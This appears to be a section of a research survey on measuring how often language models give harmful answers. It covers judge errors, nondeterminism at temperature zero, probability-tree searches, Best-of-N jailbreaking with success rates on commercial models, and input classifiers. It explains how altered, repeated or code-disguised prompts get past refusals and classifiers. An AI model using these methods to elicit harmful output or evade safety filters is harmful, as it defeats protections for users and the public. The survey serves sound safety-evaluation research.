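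Language models used as judges also change their verdicts when they see the same case again. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports a test that sent the same cases to several judges two more times. The language models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Astra, changed their verdict on 4.0% to 8.6% of the repeated cases. A moderation system called Jev changed its verdict on at most 1%, and the specialised classifier Llama Guard 3 changed none in the part of the test reported for it. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts without any attack, an evaluator can't tell whether an attack that appears to succeed 5% of the time had any effect.

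Inconsistent labeling by the judge accounts for some of the flips in Larsen's study. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five letter-for-letter identical answers to 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets (5.8%). For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such sets. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's answers, that alone would produce about 50 of the 81 flips Larsen counted for Qwen at temperature zero. Larsen ran this judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent. When Larsen kept only the answers that two different judges labeled the same way, the flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter also discards truly borderline answers, so the fall does not measure judge error.

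False alarms could also have inflated the 10,000-sample counts, but the results for Olmo, Angell and colleagues' safest model, limit how large the problem can be. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge would have flagged at least one answer to practically every request, but for 82% of the requests it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers. If the judge's errors were independent and equally likely for every request, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers was at most about 0.002%. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers would produce false alarms for at most 18% of the requests, compared with the 74% observed. The rate may well differ between models, though, and could be higher for a model that writes more incoherent text.

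Evaluators can also deal with false alarms by correcting for the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies this correction to several attacks. In one comparison, it moved a best-of-N attack, which makes many attempts with altered prompts, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper recommends that evaluators keep sampling after the first flagged answer. If the judge's precision is 60%, one flagged answer has a 60% chance of being harmful, but three have a 94% chance of including at least one that is. This works only if the judge's errors are independent, because a judge that wrongly flags a certain kind of answer every time will be wrong about all three if they are of that kind.

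*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar correction, with more reassuring results for repeated sampling as a measurement. The researchers examined the cases most likely to be false alarms, where the judge had flagged only one of many answers. After correction, success rates fell sharply in some settings, but sampling still found many more harmful answers than greedy decoding did. In most successful runs, the judge had flagged several answers, so the result did not depend on any one of them. The corrected rates are also a lower bound, because the correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. Overall, the evidence suggests that repeated sampling reveals real harmful answers, but that raw counts from a loose judge can be at least double the correct number.

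### Why temperature zero still varies

Repeating a request can change the answer even under greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same answer every time. In Larsen's study, the five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds many numbers for each token, in an order that can depend on how many other requests it is processing at the same time. This is how batch size, the main source of variation at temperature zero according to the first section,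 can affect an answer.

These errors slightly change the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. If a token has probability p and its score rises by a small amount d, its probability rises by about p(1 − p)d. With d at 0.1, a token at 50% gains 2.5 percentage points, while a token at 99% gains only 0.1. Under greedy decoding, a gain of 2.5 points changes the chosen token only if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. If they are at 40.1% and 40.0%, a tiny error can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ.

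Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured these changes directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on exam questions, repeated each run 50 times with different questions in the same batch, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90%, as the formula predicts. It grew with batch size but was similar across four types of chip and across Google models of very different sizes.

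Most changes of this kind affect the wording and not the decision to refuse. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three models with one to three billion parameters on the same prompts at different batch sizes, all at temperature zero. An automatic scorer found a changed label in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the answers with changed labels and found that only 17 had changed in behaviour. The scorer was wrong about the other 46 (73%), for instance because a refusal was worded differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it rests on one reader's judgement.

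In a larger test with 15 models, answers to safety prompts flipped about as often overall as answers to ordinary questions, so the test did not confirm that refusals are more fragile. The flip rate on safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. The models whose text changed most between batch sizes also had the most refusal flips. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In another test, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction, but the numbers are small and the overall safety rate did not change detectably.

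Kadadekar also tested whether batch size causes these flips by using batch-invariant kernels, versions of the chip's basic programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first test, using the same hardware. The standard kernels produced 22 label changes, while the batch-invariant ones produced no changes in either the labels or the text of the answers. The order of the arithmetic therefore caused the flips for these small models and this software.

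Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, is another possible source of variation. A small "draft" model proposes several tokens at a time, and the large model checks them and keeps those it accepts. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 2,859 pairs of answers with and without this method. About 91% were identical, and only 10 pairs (0.35%) differed in their safety label. To test whether an unsafe draft model could make the large model's answers less safe, Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. In all 4,006 cases, the final output was identical to the output with the ordinary draft model. This is expected at temperature zero, where the large model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself. The study does not cover higher temperatures, and its comparisons involve only small models.

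These effects are small compared with those of sampling. Larsen's flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at a temperature of 1, with the same number of answers. Larsen's rates at temperature zero are much higher than Kadadekar's 0.16%, but Larsen collected five answers per request instead of two, used three possible labels and did not remove the judge's errors by hand. Sampling also has the larger effect on a single token. A token with a probability of 45% is not drawn 55% of the time, whereas computing noise that shifts this probability by two points changes which token the model draws in only about 2% of cases.

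Computing noise matters most to someone who treats one greedy run as a fixed fact about a model. The same run can give a different result on another day, and a label that depends on a near-tie between tokens may change on a different server. But switching to batch-invariant kernels would leave nearly all the variation in ordinary use, because most of it comes from random sampling of tokens.

### Current commercial models

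The evidence on harmful requests comes from open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, except for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model included in Broadwater's study. None of these studies repeated harmful requests on the leading commercial models of 2026, so we don't know how much of the pattern applies to them. Stronger safety training may make harmful answers much rarer. It could also leave many requests with a small chance of a harmful answer, as in Olmo-3-7B.

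The nearest evidence concerns harmless or merely controversial requests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) studies whether refusing a request affects a model's answer to a smaller one, but also repeated prompts unchanged while preparing a secondary test. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered thousands of prompts once, at the companies' default settings. Jordan then sent each refused prompt, except the clearly harmful ones, four more times in new conversations. This gave about 4,500 combinations of model and prompt.

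Jordan counted a result as mixed if two judges agreed on at least three of the four labels and the agreed labels included both a refusal and a non-refusal. The number of mixed prompts ranged from 9 to 144 per model. The secondary test used 399 mixed combinations, about 9% of those Jordan repeated. So even some of the newest models in these studies do not refuse consistently, at least on prompts where a refusal is debatable.

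Jordan also wrote 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion about a type of institution, and asked nine models each question ten times. When asked directly, Opus 5 gave the opinion 29.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7%. Jordan had chosen questions that Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts, so these rates don't describe ordinary questions.

Neither result can replace a test with harmful requests, because a reasonable person might either answer or decline these prompts, much like the copyright requests that flipped so often in Larsen's study. Four repeats are also too few to find rare behaviour. If a model answered a harmful request 1% of the time, four attempts would miss it in 96% of cases, and 100 attempts would miss it in 37%.

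## Searching the low-probability branches behind a refusal

If a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, nearly all the computing in random sampling goes into writing refusals. An auditor who can read the model's next-token distributions can instead use a program to follow unlikely tokens, have a judge label the resulting text, and multiply the token probabilities to find out how likely the model was to write it. This search can find harmful answers that random sampling would need millions of attempts to produce. But it can rarely cover every possible answer, so it is much worse at showing that harmful answers are rare. Outsiders also can't use it on most commercial models, which don't reveal the full distributions.

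### Safety under other decoding settings

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) gave an early sign that standard tests miss harmful branches. Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed that open models which looked safe under their default decoding settings gave harmful answers far more often under other settings. They suggested that safety training had overfitted to the defaults.

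*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes a version of their test. This version tries 20 temperatures, 20 top-p thresholds and nine top-k values, varying one parameter at a time, for 49 settings in total. An automatic scorer then picks the worst answer to each request, and a judge labels only that answer. The attack in the first section that drew 392 answers per request had the same design.

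Later tests with random sampling found that temperature affects safety more than top-p or top-k does. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a safety score for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attack success rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8 on one set of requests, and that top-p and top-k had a milder effect. The overall effect of sampling can also be small. In *ShallowDefend*, twelve samples per request across a range of settings produced a harmful answer to at most 9% of AdvBench requests.

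### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, replaced most of the random sampling with a search. They pose what they call the jailbreak oracle problem: given a model, a prompt, decoding settings and a judge, is there any harmful answer whose probability reaches a threshold? For an answer r of n tokens, the condition is

Pr(r) ≥ ε × L_n

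Here L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of an answer sampled from the model, and the auditor chooses ε. The threshold falls with length because longer texts are less probable. Lin and colleagues estimate L_n from answers to harmless prompts and usually set ε at 10⁻⁴. At that setting, a harmful answer counts if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as typical text of the same length.

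They describe this as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but the threshold applies to the probability of one exact wording, not of harmful answers overall. If a typical 100-token text has a probability of 0.07%, as in the first section's example, the threshold is about one in 14 million. The model may still answer harmfully much more often than that, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

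For the same reason, an unsafe model can pass the test. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, split equally among a million possible harmful answers. Each has a probability of one in 100 million, so none reaches the threshold.

Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, first samples ten answers at random. If none is harmful, it has a judge score unfinished answers and explores the most promising ones first. The researchers gave BOA ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. For comparison, they sampled answers at random until they had found a harmful one or processed as many tokens as BOA.

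| Model | Harmful answer found by random sampling | Harmful answer found by BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The search raised the count for Llama 3.1 8B from 15 requests to 31, but added only three to nine for each of the other models. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing could therefore break most of the requests that BOA could.

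The extra successes probably came from less likely answers. BOA succeeded on 12.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as random sampling, when ε was 1 and only answers at least as likely as typical text counted. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁸, which allowed much less likely answers to count, raised the success rate to 31.3%.

The gap was larger between BOA and greedy decoding, which many studies of attacks use. Lin and colleagues tested both on prompts that an automated attack had written for Qwen 3 8B. Greedy decoding produced a harmful answer for 13.3% of the prompts, while BOA found one for 46.9%.

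### Why a failed search proves little

A harmful answer found by the search proves that the model can produce it under those settings. Anyone with the same model can recompute the answer's probability, and a person can read the answer to check the judge's verdict.

That check matters because BOA's judge labels an average of about 9,700 texts per prompt during the search, which gives it many chances to make a mistake. The search also favors text that the judge scores highly, including harmless text that it mistakenly scores highly. Lin and colleagues compared several judges on Llama 2 during development, and the share of prompts with a harmful answer ranged from 35% to 70% depending on the judge. They chose the judge with the highest share, which isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

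A search that finds no harmful answer is conclusive, by the judge's standard, only if the program explored every answer above the threshold before running out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 of the 128 searches ran out of time and 31 found a harmful answer. Only eight finished without finding one. The searches reached an average depth of about 23 tokens, roughly the length of one of the model's refusals. Lin and colleagues therefore describe BOA as a tool for showing that a model is unsafe, not for verifying that it is safe.

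Failed searches can help compare models. BOA found no harmful answers from a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's hidden states so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. With top-k truncation, which exposes more unlikely tokens, BOA found harmful answers to only 2.3% of the requests. This suggests that the training made harmful branches harder to reach.

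### Top-k and top-p

For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests with top-k truncation at 5, 10 or 20 tokens, compared with 24.2% under the model's default top-p of 0.9.

In the first section's example, top-p truncation kept only the first token of a refusal, which had a probability of 97%. Top-k truncation with k = 5 would also keep the four next most likely tokens, however unlikely they are. If one of them has a probability of 0.1% and begins an otherwise typical harmful answer, that answer is roughly a thousandth as likely as typical text, so it easily passes a threshold of one ten-thousandth.

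Random sampling would draw the same token only once in 1,000 attempts. This probably explains why top-k made little difference in *SafeChain* but a large one in BOA. The 90% figure shows that harmful branches exist for nearly every request, but it is only weak evidence of how often a user would encounter them.

For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no harmful answer under the default settings but did find one under other settings. Lin and colleagues think this supports the idea that safety training overfits to the default settings. It could also happen without overfitting, because the default settings remove branches that other settings keep, and because many searches ran out of time.

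### Bounded Continuation Analysis

A single harmful answer does not show how much probability lies on harmful answers altogether. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, try to measure this total with a method they call Bounded Continuation Analysis. For a prompt x and continuations y of L tokens, the quantity they want is

H_L(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × J(x, y)

where J is 1 if the judge labels the continuation harmful and 0 if not. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they build a smaller tree. At each step, they keep the most probable tokens until these hold a share α of the probability, but they never keep more than k tokens. They use α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8.

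The judge labels the end of each branch, called a leaf, as harmful (a value of 1) or harmless (a value of 0). The program then calculates the values of earlier points, working back to the start. The value of each earlier point is the sum of the values one token later, each multiplied by the probability of the token that leads to it. Suppose the two tokens kept at some point have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06 and lead to values of 0.01 and 0.5. The value at that point is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.039. The remaining 4% of the probability goes to an "unknown" outcome and adds nothing.

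Kapoor and colleagues also define a score for attacks, called generative-attack susceptibility (GAS). It is the highest harmful probability among all the prompts an attacker has tried:

GAS(q) = max H(x), over the original prompt and the attacker's q alternatives

If there are no alternatives, the score is the harmful probability of the original request. The researchers tested four models on 100 harmful requests, both directly and with 18 jailbreak templates (standard wordings meant to get around a refusal). The last column compares the analysis with full answers they sampled separately.

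| Model | Greedy ASR | GAS without templates | GAS with 18 templates | Rank correlation with sampled harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 |

All four models look perfectly safe under greedy decoding, but Mistral's measured probability of a harmful response is about 100 times Llama's. The templates change the ranking, putting both Qwen models above Mistral.

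Kapoor and colleagues argue that GAS can also distinguish models when an ASR cannot. With the templates, three of the four models had an ASR of 100%, but that ASR counted a request as a success if any answer under any template was harmful. The researchers sampled 100 answers per template, so one harmful answer in 1,800 was probably enough. The share of all sampled answers judged harmful might have distinguished the models just as well.

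### What eight tokens can show

With two branches at each of eight steps, the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves. If the tokens kept hold at least 99% of the probability at every step, the tree covers at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the probability of all eight-token continuations. Coverage can fall below 92% if the two most likely tokens hold less than 99% at some steps, because the tree drops all other tokens. If they hold 90% at every step, the tree covers only 43%.

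That may happen often. The truncation method comes from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), which checked generated text for properties such as gender bias. On 153 ordinary prompts, Google's Gemma models needed about three tokens at each step to cover an average of 90% of the probability, and Llama 2 needed more. Refusals are more predictable than ordinary text, so coverage may be better for them.

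The method can also discard a rare branch that it has room to keep. If a refusal opening has a probability of 99.5%, it satisfies the 99% rule on its own, and the program drops everything else. If 80% of the dropped continuations were harmful, they would add 0.004 to the total, as much as the score of either Qwen model. The scores of 0.002 and 0.004 could therefore be far too low, and the order of those three models is uncertain.

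The judge also bases its labels on very little text. According to the appendix, it labels the leaves directly, without first extending them into longer answers. Eight tokens are about six words, which is enough for an opening such as "Sure, here is a guide to" but too short to include the guide itself. The score therefore measures how likely the model is to begin with text the judge labels harmful. It would be too high for a model that starts helpfully and then declines, and too low for one that refuses first and complies later.

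Openings are still informative because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. To check how informative they are, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 requests with the 18 templates, sampled 100 full answers for each of the 540 combinations, and had a different judge label them. The table shows the rank correlations between the two methods' orderings of the combinations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing the highest-scoring template for each request, instead of a random one, made harmful answers 2.6 to 7.4 times as common.

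This is good evidence that the score can help testers decide where to look. It doesn't confirm the tiny probabilities measured without templates, since 100 samples would usually contain no harmful answer if the true probability were 0.002.

The score was less reliable for choosing a final prompt. The researchers used it in an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the most promising versions. Depending on the model, 38% to 73% of runs found at least one successful prompt, about as many as when a judge guided the attack. But when the researchers also used the score to choose which prompt to return, only 18% to 37% of runs returned a successful one.

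### Bounds from searching and from counting

Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers a search finds gives a lower bound on the probability that the model answers harmfully. This bound is certain, apart from the judge's errors, because exploring more of the tree can only add to the sum. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this bound to compare searching with random sampling. Their search favours text whose hidden states resemble those of harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide to harm, the bound will be weak but still correct.

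One test compared random sampling with the search on Llama-3.2-3B, using a temperature of 1 and 1,000 tokens for each method. Random sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% confidence interval of zero to 5.2% for their probability. The search found harmful answers with a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Together, the results suggest that the probability of a harmful answer is at least one in 2.4 million and probably no more than one in 19.

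Even that lower bound depends on a crude measure of harm. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so even a warning that mentioned one of the words would count. In a test on Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one harmful answer in more than 30 trillion attempts.

A search can also put an upper bound on the probability of harm if it keeps track of harmless answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most probable unfinished text and uses a judge to label each complete answer. The probability of harm is at least the total probability of the harmful answers and at most one minus the total probability of the harmless ones. Any text the program has cut off or not yet explored counts as possibly harmful. Bounded Continuation Analysis could give an upper bound for its eight-token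 openings by adding the probability of the "unknown" outcome to its score.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, limiting each answer to 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the search gave an average lower bound of 9% and an average upper bound of 32% on the probability of a toxic answer. This took about 560 runs of the model per prompt, each producing one next-token distribution. The same number of runs would generate about 17 random 32-token answers. Estimating the probability from those answers would typically give a 95% confidence interval about 40 percentage points wide, whereas the search's bounds were 23 points apart.

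With more computation, random sampling catches up with the search. When the researchers made the search ten times as fine, it needed about 4,070 runs per prompt, but the gap between the bounds only narrowed to 18 points. The same computation would produce about 127 random answers, giving an interval of roughly 14 points at that level of toxicity. The search improves slowly because the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of unlikely texts, which it has to examine one at a time. Longer answers make this worse, so random sampling gives much more useful upper bounds for answers of ordinary length.

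## Best-of-N attacks: many attempts with altered prompts

Searching through a model's next-token distributions requires access to them, but a best-of-N attack requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that this was enough to get harmful answers from every leading model they tested.

In a Best-of-N attack, a program makes a small random change to the text of a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sends it to the model. A judge labels the answer as harmful or harmless. If the answer is harmless, the program makes a new random change to the original request and tries again, until it gets a harmful answer or has made N attempts. The attempts are independent because the program doesn't use earlier failures to choose the next change. For each request, the probability of getting at least one harmful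 answer in N attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average probability of a harmful answer over all the random changes.

The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a temperature of 1 and up to 10,000 attempts per request. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
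| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single unaltered attempt succeeded for one of 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A run with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9. All six models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the figures don't describe current products.

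Hughes and colleagues read every answer that the automatic judge flagged, which removed many of the false alarms that repeated attempts produce. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, though they describe most successes as comprehensive. Their check also lowered some rates slightly, because the program stopped at the first flagged answer. If a person then overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded.

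Requests that needed many attempts on one model usually needed many on the others too, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The procedure also worked with requests in images and speech.

### Separating the random draw from the altered prompt

Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times to measure how much of this success came from random sampling alone. With 500 attempts, altered prompts succeeded on 24% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times those for the unaltered requests, which implies that repeating the unaltered requests succeeded on about 7%, 2.5% and 19% of them.

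The paper probably swaps the figures for GPT-4o and Claude. Its cost table lists 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude, also for 500 attempts. If the table is right, the 22-fold gain was on Claude, and random sampling alone reached about 2.5% on Claude and 19% on GPT-4o. Either way, random sampling produced some harmful answers from all three models, and altering the prompts produced many more.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests. Repeating the unchanged prompt with random sampling got a harmful answer to 52 requests, and randomly changing the prompt raised this to 89. Since repetition already worked on about half of the requests, altered prompts could not have multiplied the success rate by 22.

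Hughes and colleagues then repeated the tests at temperature zero, where only computing noise can make two answers to the same prompt differ. Sending an unaltered request 500 times barely raised the success rate over sending it once, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altered prompts still worked, with a success rate only 0.7% lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus. The largest drop was 27.7%, on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

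The attack doesn't require random sampling, because changing the prompt can be enough to make greedy decoding pick a different opening. If a company fixed the temperature at zero, people would gain little by repeating a request, but they could still gain by altering it.

### Prompts that work once

When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. For text prompts at temperature 1, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked again or nearly always failed.

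These rates are high compared with the rate for an ordinary altered prompt. On most requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answer in the first 100 attempts, so the average altered prompt probably worked less than 1% of the time on a typical request. If all altered prompts were equally likely to work, the successful ones would also have worked less than 1% of the time when repeated. The random changes must therefore produce a few prompts that are much more effective than the rest. The random draw still matters, because most of the successful prompts fail more often than they work.

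The low reliability matters little to someone who needs only one harmful answer, but a lot to someone who wants a prompt that others can reuse. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that an attack's success rate can fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed on more than one attempt.

### New prompts or more answers per prompt

A variant of the attack makes N altered prompts and draws M answers to each. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula for its success rate. If request b with alteration a has harm probability p_{b,a}, then

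ASR@(N, M) = mean over b of (1 − [mean over a of (1 − p_{b,a})^M]^N)

The term (1 − p_{b,a})^M is the chance that all M answers to one altered prompt are harmless. Its mean over the possible alterations is the chance that a randomly altered prompt fails. Raising this mean to the power N gives the chance that all N prompts fail.

The table applies the formula to one request and 100 answers. In both invented cases, the average harm probability is 0.3%.

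| Division of 100 answers | Every prompt works 0.3% of the time | 1% of prompts work 30% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one answer each | 26% | 26% |
| 10 prompts, ten answers each | 26% | 9% |
| One prompt, 100 answers | 26% | 1% |

For a fixed number of answers, using a new prompt for every attempt is therefore never worse on average than drawing several answers per prompt, and it is far better when only a few prompts are effective. Biroli reports that reusing prompts can still be more efficient once the attacker accounts for the computation required.

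Biroli tested the formula on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing the text. The analysis splits a model's resistance, measured on a logarithmic scale, into a part that is the same for every alteration and a part that varies between alterations. The common part made up nearly nine tenths of the average resistance for Gemma-2-9B but about one sixth for Llama-3.1-8B, so success on Llama depended much more on finding an effective alteration. The strength of the noise differed between models, so these shares may not apply to ordinary changes in the text.

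Repeated attempts help only if they can have different results. Zhang and colleagues found that in part of their own experiment they had sent an identical prompt 100 times at temperature zero, so the 100 answers were in effect copies of one attempt. The problem could not be seen in any individual answer. They repeated the experiment at a temperature of 1 and recommend that researchers report the number of distinct answers per request, divided by N. This share was between 0.97 and 1 in the main repeated runs. It can also be low in a sound experiment, because a filter may return the same standard refusal every time it blocks a prompt.

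### Dividing a budget between prompts and answers

Other attacks improve a prompt step by step instead of changing it at random. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* treats improving the prompt and drawing more answers as competing uses of a fixed computing budget. The researchers tested five such attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with up to eight billion parameters.

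One step of improving a prompt takes 35 to 392 times as much computing as sampling one answer, depending on the attack. For GCG, the ratio is 92, so 250 steps take as much computing as 23,000 answers. The standard version of GCG samples only one answer, at the end. Using more of the same total computing to sample answers raised the success rates of these attacks by up to 37 percentage points. With 100 to 200 answers, an attack could also match the harmfulness of its standard version, in some cases with a hundredth of the computing.

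Much of the gain was possible because most of the attacks barely improved their prompts. When the researchers sampled 50 answers at each step, only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent those of an attack called PAIR, consistently became more effective. The improved GCG prompts led to fewer refusals, but the answers the model did give were no more likely to be highly harmful.

A better prompt reduces the number of attempts an attack needs. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain requests succeeded 46% of the time with 50 answers and 65% with 1,000, whereas prompts improved by GCG succeeded 79% of the time with 50. Hughes and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined random changes to the prompt with a prefix from another published attack. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to the best-of-N attack cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate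 from 6,000 to fewer than 300.

The number of answers also changes which model looks safer:

| Model attacked with GCG | Success with one answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

The third row is a model trained with Qi and colleagues' method of recovering from a harmful beginning. With one answer per request, the training appears to stop the attack almost completely, but sampling 50 answers shows that requests often still had a small chance of getting a harmful one. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, worked better in this test. They did less well against Hughes and colleagues' 10,000 attempts, which got harmful answers to 52% of requests from a model with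 this defence.

The ranking of attacks can also change. In a test on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request up to 25 times with one that uses a fixed template once. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points when both could make up to five attempts. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack runs, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

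### Checking the prompt before the model answers

An input classifier checks a prompt before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer before or while the user receives it. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the input classifier and runs it several times on each prompt. Each "dangerous" verdict adds two points, each "safe" verdict subtracts one, and a positive total blocks the prompt. With five runs, two "dangerous" verdicts are enough to block it.

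Reading a prompt several times makes a harmful one less likely to get past the checker by chance. If the checker flags a harmful prompt 80% of the time, a single reading lets it through 20% of the time. Five independent readings under this rule let it through 0.7% of the time.

The check blocked all 1,045 altered prompts that Hughes and colleagues listed as successful against various leading models. Armstrong and colleagues also produced 1,000 prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B, and the check blocked 99.8% or 99.9% of them, depending on which model ran it. It blocked at most one of 250 ordinary prompts.

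These results are strong, but even a check that misses few successful attacks can let one through when N is large. Suppose that altered prompts work 1% of the time and that the check misses 0.2% of the successful ones. The chance of success per attempt falls from 1% to 0.002%, which still gives an 18% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts if the misses are spread evenly. Armstrong and colleagues tested a fixed collection of prompts, not an attacker who changes tactics in response to the check. Their ordinary prompts also give little information about how the check handles harmless requests that look dangerous.

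Zhang and colleagues measured how different kinds of repetition affect two defences. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that reads the prompt. SAGE is a self-check that tells the model to assess the request before answering it, all in one reply. The table shows how many of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B got at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts each.

| What the attacker sends | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
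|---|---|---|---|
| The same plain request | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random changes to the characters | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| A new wording each time | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| The same request, disguised as code | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A new wording each time, disguised as code | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The classifier always gives the same verdict for the same prompt, so an attacker has to change the prompt to get another chance of getting past it. The kind of change matters as well as the number of prompts. New wordings got past Llama Guard far more often than random character changes did, while the opposite was true of another classifier, WildGuard.

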